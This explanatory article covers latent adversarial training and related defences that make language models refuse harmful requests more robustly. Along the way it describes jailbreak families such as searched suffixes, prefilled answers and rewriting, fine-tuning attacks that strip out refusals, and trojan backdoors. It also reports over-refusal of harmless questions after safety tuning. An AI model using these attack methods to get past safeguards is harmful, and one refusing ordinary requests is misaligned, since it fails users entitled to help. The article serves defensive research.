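# Training Language Models to Refuse Under Worst-Case Shifts of Their Internal Representations, and What It Costs

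## What does ordinary safety fine-tuning teach a model, and what does it leave exposed?

Latent adversarial training is a method for making large language models refuse harmful requests more reliably. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and companies that build chat assistants on these networks train them to decline some requests, such as for help building a bomb. The usual training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals. Latent adversarial training adds an adversary, a search procedure that alters the numbers inside the network to weaken the refusal as much as possible. The model then learns to refuse under that alteration. Researchers turned to this method because refusals learned in the usual way fail under fairly simple attacks. The method also makes the model less useful, though how much less depends a good deal on what one measures.

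### How a request becomes a refusal

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in a typical model with seven or eight billion parameters. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the running vector. The vector's value for one token at one layer is that token's representation, or latent activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It samples a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to generate the rest of the reply.

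Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a model as two functions applied in sequence. The first, f, maps text to the activations at some layer, a table with one row of numbers per token. The second, g, maps that table to the output probabilities. Ordinary training adjusts both functions without directly perturbing the activations passed from f to g, while latent adversarial training does perturb them.

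These vectors carry information about what the model is about to do. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a probe, a linear classifier that takes only a model's final hidden state (one of these vectors) and predicts with high accuracy whether a refusal will follow. A linear classifier only compares a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a threshold, so the information must be easy to extract. However, the examples of non-refusal came from harmless prompts, so the probe may partly have learned to detect harmful subject matter. The refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, relies on the same linear pattern.

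A refusal is a reply that declines a request. A typical one is "I'm sorry, but as a large language model I can't do that" (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*). The wording varies little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model from Google opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to give an answer that its developers trained it to withhold. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains that answer.

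### Refusal training

Language models learn most of what they know, including a good deal that is dangerous, from pretraining on web text. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples then shapes how they answer, including when they refuse. Developers use supervised fine-tuning on sample replies, reinforcement learning from human ratings, direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of better and worse replies) and, more recently, deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) groups these methods together because each supervises only the model's output text. The number of methods has grown for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) contrasts training on short templated refusals, which can restore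 refusal while substantially weakening reasoning, with training on long safety-reasoning traces distilled from a stronger model.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on the mixture. In one example, the instruction asks for a guide to breaking into a house, and the reply apologizes and offers help with something legal. Adding 500 to 1,000 such pairs made the model's answers much less harmful and barely changed its scores on three standard question-answering tests. But the protection depended on how requests were worded. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions did. With 2,000 safety examples, the model also responded with exaggerated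 caution to more than half of a set of harmless questions that merely sounded alarming, such as how to kill weeds. This over-refusal appeared even though the training involved no adversary.

A fuller version of refusal training also shows the model what not to write. Its data come in triples: a harmful request x, a refusal c (the chosen answer) and a harmful answer r (the rejected one). Sheshadri and colleagues had Mistral-7B write the requests, Zephyr-7B-Beta, a model tuned for helpfulness, write the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat write the refusals. Two losses, quantities that training drives down, act on each triple. Both come from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*:

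$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log P_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(r \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here P_θ(c | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the refusal after reading the request. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. It is about 2.3 when that answer has probability 0.9 and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1, so it has little effect once the harmful answer is improbable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for any long text, so the away loss has a substantial effect only if the code applies it token by token. Sheshadri and colleagues write out this token-by-token form for their unlearning experiments.

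The exact form of the away loss is not settled. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability directly. This quantity has no lower bound, so the paper adds a cut-off to stop training from lowering it indefinitely. In its experiments, the HarmBench form gave a considerably worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

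On their own, these losses would wreck the model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues observe that fine-tuning on nothing but harmful prompts and refusals soon yields a model that refuses everything. When they also pushed LLaMA 7B away from harmful answers, it replied to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm", and even with harmful prompts at 5% of the mixture it broke down into repeating one token. Refusal training therefore needs a retain loss, computed on harmless data. It can reward good answers to ordinary requests, or it can penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the new model's predictions and the original's. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from the KL version. The full objective is then

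$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[-\log P_\theta(c_i \mid x_i) - \log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(r_i \mid x_i)\bigr)\Bigr] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The sum runs over the N requests exactly as they appear in the training set, with no term for changes to x or to the activations that x produces. This is empirical risk minimisation, the default in machine learning. It trains the model to do well on average over the examples in the hope that new inputs will resemble them, but an attacker picks inputs that don't.

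Ordinary safety fine-tuning still gives some protection against attacks it didn't train on. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, with no adversary, the success rate of one attack that supplies the opening of the answer fell from 48.8% to 13.5%, and the rate for another that searches for a disruptive string fell from 19.7% to 3.9%. But the success rate of attacks in which a second model rewrites the request rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

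### Suppression and removal

The usual explanation for these gaps is that fine-tuning suppresses harmful behaviour but leaves the ability behind it in place. Refusal training starts with a model that has already been trained on harmful material. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes attempts to keep the ability from forming by deleting that material from the pretraining data. This may work better against complex tasks such as weapon development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text, but it is hard to find every harmful passage in such a large dataset.

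Some of the early evidence came from toy models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities, such as counting how often one letter occurs in a string, they had compiled in by hand or trained in with artificial grammars. They then fine-tuned the models on a neighbouring task, such as counting a different letter. The old ability usually survived. Fine-tuning had added a thin transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper, and pruning a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, brought the old behaviour back. They found the same in a model trained on simple children's stories. These models and tasks are much simpler than a chat assistant handling a request about explosives, so the findings may not carry over.

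In 2024, Qi and colleagues took base models, which have had no safety training, and forced each reply to begin with a refusal phrase. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Even a model with no refusal training will continue a refusal once someone has started it. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few words, and that seems to be mostly what happens. Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their base versions on the same harmful answers, measuring the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

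Neither standard method trains the model to refuse beyond the opening of a response. Human writers don't write sample answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Under reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful text, so it is rarely penalised for it. The resulting behaviour is easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

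Unlearning methods, which aim to erase dangerous knowledge and not just hide it, have the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a single batch of two documents for up to 20 steps. With the ordinary unlearning methods, the models regained on average 74.7% of the performance they had lost on tests of biology and computer security. Two documents can hardly contain the answers to those tests, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

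Work from 2026 largely agrees. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that light retraining cut the safety scores of leading models by about 50 percentage points on average. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) collects evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If so, the model still recognizes harm, but that recognition no longer leads it to refuse.

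How deep the change goes, however, depends on the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation and then a decision token. It diverges from the untrained model throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. The two models then converge again, so the harmful continuation is presumably still available if an attacker gets past the decision. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on safety reasoning and preference optimisation on three models of eight or nine billion parameters. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. But no method managed to avoid reliance on a few fragile components, preserve general capability and keep refusals correctable by small edits all at once. Suppression therefore looks like a property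 of the common recipes rather than of fine-tuning in general, but none of these studies has shown removal.

Attackers have found several ways through, and the same families recur throughout the literature:

- gradient-searched suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless tokens that an optimiser finds and the attacker adds to the request;
- rewriting by another model, which rephrases the request until the target complies;
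- prefilled answers, where the attacker supplies the first words of the reply;
- repeated sampling, which draws many replies and needs only one of them to be harmful;
- many-example prompts, which put a long run of compliant exchanges before the request.

Qi and colleagues trace the suffixes, prefilled answers and repeated sampling to the same weakness, since each gets the reply past the point where a refusal would have begun. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a model may withstand an optimised string and still comply when the same request is rewritten in the past tense or in another language. They attribute this additional weakness to training that averages over a finite list of requests.

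### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training changes the objective itself. The standard form comes from image recognition, where tiny alterations to a picture, invisible to people, can make a classifier name the wrong object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the average loss with an average of worst cases:

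$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

For each example x with correct label y, the inner part of the objective searches a set S of allowed alterations for the δ that raises the loss L the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the attacked examples. If the worst-case loss on an example is small, no alteration in S makes the model fail on it. The objective gives no guarantee about alterations outside S.

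Mądry and colleagues ran the inner search by projected gradient descent, which steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls δ back whenever it leaves S. The loss has many separate peaks, which in theory makes the highest one very hard to find, but searches restarted from 100,000 random points around each of five images reached peaks of nearly the same height. This suggests that a search that takes little compute finds something close to the worst case. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

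This scheme needs some changes for language models. An attacker who wants a harmful answer has no reason to keep the alteration small or preserve the prompt's meaning, so Mazeika and colleagues describe the goal as restricting what the model can output, whereas image researchers wanted predictions that vary smoothly. The attack usually looks for the alteration that makes a particular harmful answer r most likely, and the model then trains on the toward and away losses with that alteration in place. Strictly speaking, the attacker and trainer no longer optimize the same quantity, unlike in the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

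The larger difficulty is searching for attacks. Pixels vary continuously, so a small step along the gradient gives another valid image, and one to five gradient computations are enough to make a usable attack. Tokens are discrete, so an embedding moved along the gradient generally matches no token, and the search has to try real replacements one after another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 10^90 possible values. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to guide which replacements it tries, but Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate that it still takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. They avoided this computation by training on prompts that human testers had written, but the training did not help against searched suffixes, which succeeded 95% or 96% of the time with it and 96% of the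 time without it.

Mazeika and colleagues made the search fast enough to use during training. GCG took 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce one attack string against a seven-billion-parameter model. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), updates the model 500 times, using eight attack strings each time. Generating all of those strings from scratch would take a single A100 about eight weeks. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 strings throughout training. At each update it draws eight, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and computes the away loss, the toward loss and an ordinary fine-tuning loss that preserves usefulness. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

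GCG succeeded against the resulting model, built on Mistral 7B, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. The model resisted every attack in the benchmark better than the comparable model without R2D2, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including those that use another model to rewrite the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks at once. That would multiply the compute required, which was already thousands of times that of plain refusal training.

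Another option is to change S, the set of allowed alterations. *MixAT* (2025) treats most of these defences as one training problem with different choices of S, which can be rewritten prompts, added tokens, or bounded shifts of the token embeddings. Latent adversarial training extends the shifts to the hidden layers. When the adversary changes vectors instead of words, every gradient step lands on a permitted point, and Xhonneux and colleagues use only ten steps per attack. However, most of the points this adversary can reach don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

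## How is a model trained to refuse under the worst-case shift of its representations?

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) train a model against shifts of its activations, including shifts that no text would produce, in the hope that it will also withstand inputs that nobody listed in advance. They are concerned with those inputs rather than with an attacker who can change the activations directly. Developers look for failures by trying inputs, and there are so many possible inputs that they miss some. This is clearest with trojans, where someone poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a particular trigger appears. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has almost no chance of typing it. But the part of the network that produces the bad behaviour is always there, and a shift of the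 activations might switch it on without the trigger.

The idea was used earlier in image recognition. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that classifiers that withstood altered pictures were still highly sensitive to small shifts in their hidden layers. It introduced a fine-tuning technique called latent adversarial training to correct this, which also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. Casper and colleagues also credit posts on the subject by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn from between 2019 and 2022.

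### Untargeted training

Casper and colleagues take the worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues and move the alteration from the input x to the activations f(x), which g then turns into an output:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Here y_i is the desired output for example x_i, and ε is the perturbation budget, the maximum size of the shift δ_i. The method is untargeted because the adversary succeeds whenever the loss goes up, whatever the model outputs instead. Casper and colleagues also clip each shifted activation to the range of the unshifted activations in the same batch, to reduce the risk that the search ends up in a region irrelevant to the network's normal operation.

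They tested the method in the same way on image classification, text classification and text generation. They planted eight trojans in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data without triggers, using either ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random shifts of the same size as the latent ones. They then measured performance on clean data, on kinds of attack not included in training, and on the trojans. Since a larger ε usually makes a model more robust but worsens its performance on clean data, they ran each method with several values of ε, saved many checkpoints and compared the Pareto frontiers, the best combinations of clean and robust performance that each method could reach.

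On images, latent training clearly outperformed adversarial training on the pixels. With ResNet-50, a standard classifier, every point on every frontier came from a latent-trained model. Latent training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than pixel training for 18 held-out attacks, 68% more for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, and 1.5% more for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture. Most checkpoints from the pixel-trained runs were less robust to the held-out attacks than the model had been before.

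The results for language were weaker. In a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, the advantage in area was 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for trojans. For generation, Casper and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable replies, then on desirable replies only, and measured how much it had forgotten the undesirable ones. Latent training did better than adversarial training on the BeaverTails dataset. On Anthropic's human preference dataset, all the methods fell on roughly the same line, probably because the preferred and rejected replies were so alike. Latent training removed trojans better with Anthropic's data, and adversarial training removed them better with BeaverTails, although the trojans were identical. Under some settings, all three methods, including random shifts, left a trojan more firmly embedded than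 before.

In the language experiments, the rival method shifted the token embeddings, because searching over real text would have been too slow. The experiments therefore compare two places to shift vectors, and they don't show how either method compares with training on typed attacks. Casper and colleagues also didn't test jailbreaks, so their paper left the main question open for chat models.

### Giving the adversary a target

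An untargeted adversary looks for the shift that makes a refusal least likely, and that shift may only turn the reply into gibberish. A model that learns to stay coherent under such shifts hasn't necessarily learned to withhold bomb instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) therefore gave the adversary a particular harmful answer to aim for.

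With c for the refusal and r for the harmful answer, as before, the two adversaries solve different problems:

$$\text{untargeted:}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\,c\bigr) \qquad\quad \text{targeted:}\;\; \min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\,r\bigr)$$

The untargeted adversary makes the refusal fit badly, while the targeted one makes the harmful answer fit well. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues actually use both pressures at once. If P_θ(r | x, δ) is the probability of the harmful answer when δ is added to the activations of the request, the adversary minimises

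$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x,\delta) - \log\bigl(1-P_\theta(c \mid x,\delta)\bigr)$$

This is the toward and away pair from refusal training with the two answers swapped. The model then trains on the pair in its usual order, with the adversary's best shift δ* in place:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[-\log P_\theta(c_i \mid x_i,\delta_i^{*}) - \log\bigl(1-P_\theta(r_i \mid x_i,\delta_i^{*})\bigr)\Bigr] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

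If every δ* is set to zero, the method is identical to refusal training, so any difference between the two comes from the shift. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

The same scheme works with other training losses, and Sheshadri and colleagues also tested it on trojans. They took five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger word that made the model answer harmful requests helpfully, and fine-tuned each with direct preference optimisation, without using the trigger. This barely helped, and in one model it strengthened the trojan. The fine-tuning worked when they added shifts that pushed the model towards harmful replies. For one trigger, a separate model that scores harmlessness rated the replies at −6.95 before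 training, −1.27 after preference optimisation alone and 2.78 after preference optimisation with the shifts. In this experiment the developers knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, but not what triggered it. The trojans of Casper and colleagues produced nonsense strings unlike anything in the training data, which may partly explain why their results were so mixed.

Targeted shifts also made unlearning harder to reverse. Retraining on two documents restored 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% without the shifts. More than half still came back, so Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support but do not confirm the hypothesis that the method removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

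### One training step

Take a single request x with its refusal c and its harmful answer r. A training step goes as follows.

1. The model reads the request, and the program records the activations at each layer under attack. It creates a shift vector for every token of the request at each of these layers.
2. The program adds the shifts to the activations, lets the remaining layers run, and computes the attack loss from the probabilities that the model now gives to r and c. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, shows how each number in the shift should change to reduce this loss. The weights stay fixed.
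3. The shift takes a small step in that direction. If it has become longer than ε, the program scales it back to length ε. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, typically 8 to 16 times.
4. Now the shift stays fixed and the weights move. The program computes the defence loss with the shift still in place, and updates the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
5. The program adds the retain loss, which comes from harmless requests with no shift at all. It may update the weights several times before it discards the shift and moves on to the next batch.

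The third step is what makes this projected gradient descent. In symbols, with step size η,

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\bigl(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\bigr), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(v) = v\cdot\min\Bigl(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|_2}\Bigr)$$

The shifts with L2 norm up to ε form a ball, and the function Π_ε scales any shift outside the ball back to its surface. For example, if ε is 6 and a step produces a shift of length 8, Π_ε multiplies the shift by 0.75. The shifts are applied only during training, so the finished model has the same structure as the original and runs at the same speed.

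Sheshadri and colleagues shift only the representations of the request's tokens, not the answer's. The adversary's loss and the model's loss are computed on the same request but on different answers, r and c. The fifth word of r, for example, is unrelated to the fifth word of c, so a shift found for one would be meaningless when applied to the other.

### The settings people use

In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attack the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32-layer models. They limit the size of each layer's shift separately. Their full method also shifts the token embeddings. They chose the size limit, ε, by trying a range of values.

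Later implementations mostly use the same settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) trains LAT models as baselines with 16 attack steps, 4 weight updates per attack, ε = 6, and shifts at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth et al., 2026) uses the same settings, plus shifts at layer 30, for an unusual variant that trains on 66 statements from personality questionnaires, with no harmful requests and no retain loss. Both groups froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small extra matrices whose output the model adds to that of the existing ones.

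*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports ε = 2, with 8 attack steps and 2 updates, at four layers about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through the network. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) attacks a single layer in models that classify film reviews. Its best results came at layer 4 with ε = 1.0 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 8 with ε = 1.5 for a smaller Qwen model, and layer 4 with ε = 0.5 for a smaller Pythia model.

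A budget of 6 in one model isn't necessarily more severe than a budget of 1 in another, because the typical size of an activation can differ between neurons, layers and models, whereas pixels all share one scale. Casper and colleagues tried measuring shifts relative to each neuron's normal spread and found no clear difference in results. They acknowledge that the size of a latent shift is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. In practice, people try a range of values and keep the one with the best trade-off.

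Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers at once usually worked better than attacking one, and after some experimenting they settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. A likely reason is that a model attacked at only one layer can learn to correct the shift in the layers after it. If the shift always arrives at layer 8, layers 9 to 12 can learn to cancel it, and the model isn't trained against a disturbance that first appears at layer 20. Real jailbreaks change the activations at every depth. Attacking several layers also makes the result depend less on picking the right layer, and Casper and colleagues found that the single-layer method was sensitive to that choice. However, for one unlearning method that edits the activations at a chosen layer, Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by attacking just before that layer.

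This training takes more tuning than refusal training does. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the dataset, the layers and the size of the shift all strongly affected the results, and that runs became unstable unless they mixed in ordinary fine-tuning and handled numerical errors. Combining latent shifts with R2D2, which trains on suffixes found by search, was too unstable to use.

### A toy refusal score

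The following example is invented, and far simpler than any real model, but it shows what a worst-case shift does. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse from a single vector h, by computing the score

$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b, \qquad \|w\| = 1,\; b = 0$$

The model refuses if the score is positive and complies otherwise. A harmful request produces an h with a score of 2, so the model refuses. This answer is already correct, so refusal training changes the model little.

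Suppose an adversary can add a shift δ of length at most 3, which changes the score to w·h + w·δ. The worst shift points directly against w, so δ = −3w. The score falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the model complies. In general, the worst shift of length ε lowers the score by ε, so the model refuses under every permitted shift only if its unshifted score is greater than ε. Training must therefore raise the score of this request from 2 to above 3. If the score reaches 3.5, the worst shift of length 3 leaves it at 0.5 and the model still refuses, but the worst shift of length 4 would make it comply.

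Training can raise the score by changing the layers before the attack, which moves h, or the layers after it, which turns w. Just making w longer doesn't work, because doubling w doubles the score to 4 but also doubles the damage to 6. For harmful requests, training has to increase the distance between h and the boundary where the score is zero, preferably without shifting harmless requests in the same direction.

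The toy model also explains why training on random shifts has so little effect. The residual stream of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 dimensions. A random shift of length 3 in that space is nearly at right angles to w and typically changes the score by about 3/√4096, or 0.05. The request that scored 2 would still score about 1.95, and the model would learn almost nothing from it. An adversary that follows the gradient can lower the score about sixty times as much with a shift of the same length.

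The toy example is misleading in one respect. It has only two outcomes, so pushing the model away from refusal is the same as pushing it towards compliance, and a targeted adversary has no advantage over an untargeted one. The distinction matters in a real model because many different replies are not refusals, and most of them are harmless nonsense.

### Why the search gives no guarantee

In the toy model, the gradient of the score is w everywhere, so with a step size of 1 the search reaches the exact worst case, −3w, in three steps. In a real network, the gradient changes from point to point. The best direction at the starting point may stop being the best after a few steps, and the search can settle on a shift that is more damaging than any nearby shift but less damaging than one elsewhere in the ball. The damage the search finds is therefore a lower bound on the possible damage, and a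 model that refuses under the shift found in 16 steps may comply under one that the search missed.

Mądry and colleagues found evidence that a search that uses little compute comes close to the worst case, but they studied small image classifiers, and the result may not hold for the activations of a transformer with billions of parameters. Training also changes the weights after each search, so even an exact worst case would be out of date after one update.

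Even a perfect search around each training example would not remove the error that comes from having too few examples. Hu and colleagues argue that existing methods neglect this error, but deal fairly well with the error from searching imperfectly.

A jailbreak also doesn't have to be a small shift of the original request. Each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a suffix added after the request leaves the request's activations unchanged and affects the model only through the new positions it adds. Training shifted the activations of the request tokens and did not include those later positions. Experiments show that the trained model often resists suffixes anyway, so what it learned under one kind of disturbance can carry over to another, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will.

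The adversary's target narrows what the model practises against as well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, point out that each search in the existing methods yields a single shift, and so prepares the model for a single kind of harmful reply. Usually that is plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also lead to harmful role play, code or text in other languages. Their version drops the fixed harmful answer. It learns a whole set of directions v_1, …, v_K at an early layer, and for each direction measures c_k, the average change that it causes at a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. The search then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix C whose columns are these changes, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and satisfies

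$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only when the columns are perpendicular. Two columns of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular and about 1.41 if they are identical, so the search favors directions with large effects that differ from one another. Each direction must also act consistently across requests, because changes that point different ways for different requests cancel in the average.

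Chen and colleagues used 512 such directions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on only the 64 most dissimilar ones gave the same robustness, which suggests that variety matters more than number. Fine-tuning on the same refusals without any shift reached the lowest training loss of the versions they compared but left the model much easier to attack. Sheshadri and colleagues compute the retain loss without any shift, whereas Chen and colleagues add the shifts to harmless requests too and penalise the model for departing from the original model's normal answers. This discourages the model from learning to refuse whenever its activations look disturbed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because adding a vector to the activations explores only straight-line directions close to the existing activations.

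### Shifting only the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as latent adversarial training for chat models. In terms of g(f(x)), it makes f nothing more than the table that looks up an embedding for each token, and g the entire transformer. The adversary replaces the embeddings E(v_1), …, E(v_n) of the request by

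$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\ldots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_j\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } j$$

Each of the attack's ten steps moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the model's average embedding length, using 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma and Phi-3-Mini models. A shift can therefore be at most 5 to 10% as long as a typical embedding. This relative limit is easier to interpret than an absolute one like 6.

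The adversary only tries to make the harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered a second attack that would make the refusal less likely, but left it for future work because of the extra computation. The model then trains with a toward loss, an away loss, and a utility loss on ordinary conversations. The refusal is the same short sentence for every request. Xhonneux and colleagues also devised CAPO, a version based on preference optimisation that compares the new model's probabilities with those of the original model. This comparison keeps the two models close, so CAPO needs no harmless data.

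CAT's main attraction was speed. It finds one adversarial example in 20 passes through the model, counting both forward and backward passes, while R2D2 needs 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether robustness to shifted embeddings would carry over to attacks made of real words, and it largely did.

Hu and colleagues have since simplified the method. They set ε to infinity, mainly to have one fewer setting to tune, so only the fixed number of gradient steps now limits how far the embeddings can move in the "worst case". They also replaced the utility loss with a KL retain loss, as Sheshadri and colleagues had done, and dropped the cut-offs on the toward and away losses. In preliminary experiments, these changes improved the trade-off between usefulness and robustness.

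CAT, which perturbs the embeddings, is a special case of latent adversarial training, and the full method of Sheshadri and colleagues includes it. In theory, an adversary at the embeddings can influence every later layer, but only through what the first layers pass on. An adversary at layer 24 can directly produce a state that no small change to the embeddings would produce.

### Circuit breakers

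Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also train on a model's internal representations, but they involve no adversary. Assogba and colleagues give the loss in their re-implementation. Let h be the original model's activations at a chosen layer and h′ those of the model in training. With x_s for harmful material and x_r for harmless material, training minimises

$$c_s\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\bigr) + c_r\cdot\|h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\|_2$$

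The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the representation of harmful material until it is perpendicular to its original direction, at which point the term is zero and has no further effect. The second term is a retain loss that acts on activations rather than output probabilities. Assogba and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. Over 500 training steps, the weight on the first term fell by half, while the weight on the second rose from zero to match it.

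The circuit-breaker objective changes the representations that harmful material produces as it stands. It has no inner maximum, so it doesn't account for what would happen if those representations were disturbed. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to write a refusal, whereas a circuit breaker only has to stop the harmful answer, and the resulting text may be garbled. In tests by Assogba and colleagues, fluency fell almost to zero for three of the four models trained with circuit breakers. They rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, so the low scores partly reflect the method working as intended, though users might still prefer a clear refusal to gibberish.

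### How the methods compare with refusal training

| | What training shifts | Data about harmful requests | Computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | Requests and refusals, often harmful answers too | 1× | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Targeted LAT | Request tokens at several layers, usually with the embeddings | Requests, refusals and harmful answers | About 9× | Weights, activations and gradients |
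| CAT | Request embeddings | Requests, one fixed refusal and harmful answers | About 9× | Weights, embeddings and gradients |
| Circuit breakers | Nothing, though the loss acts on activations | Harmful material | No search, but extra passes through the original model | Weights, activations and gradients |

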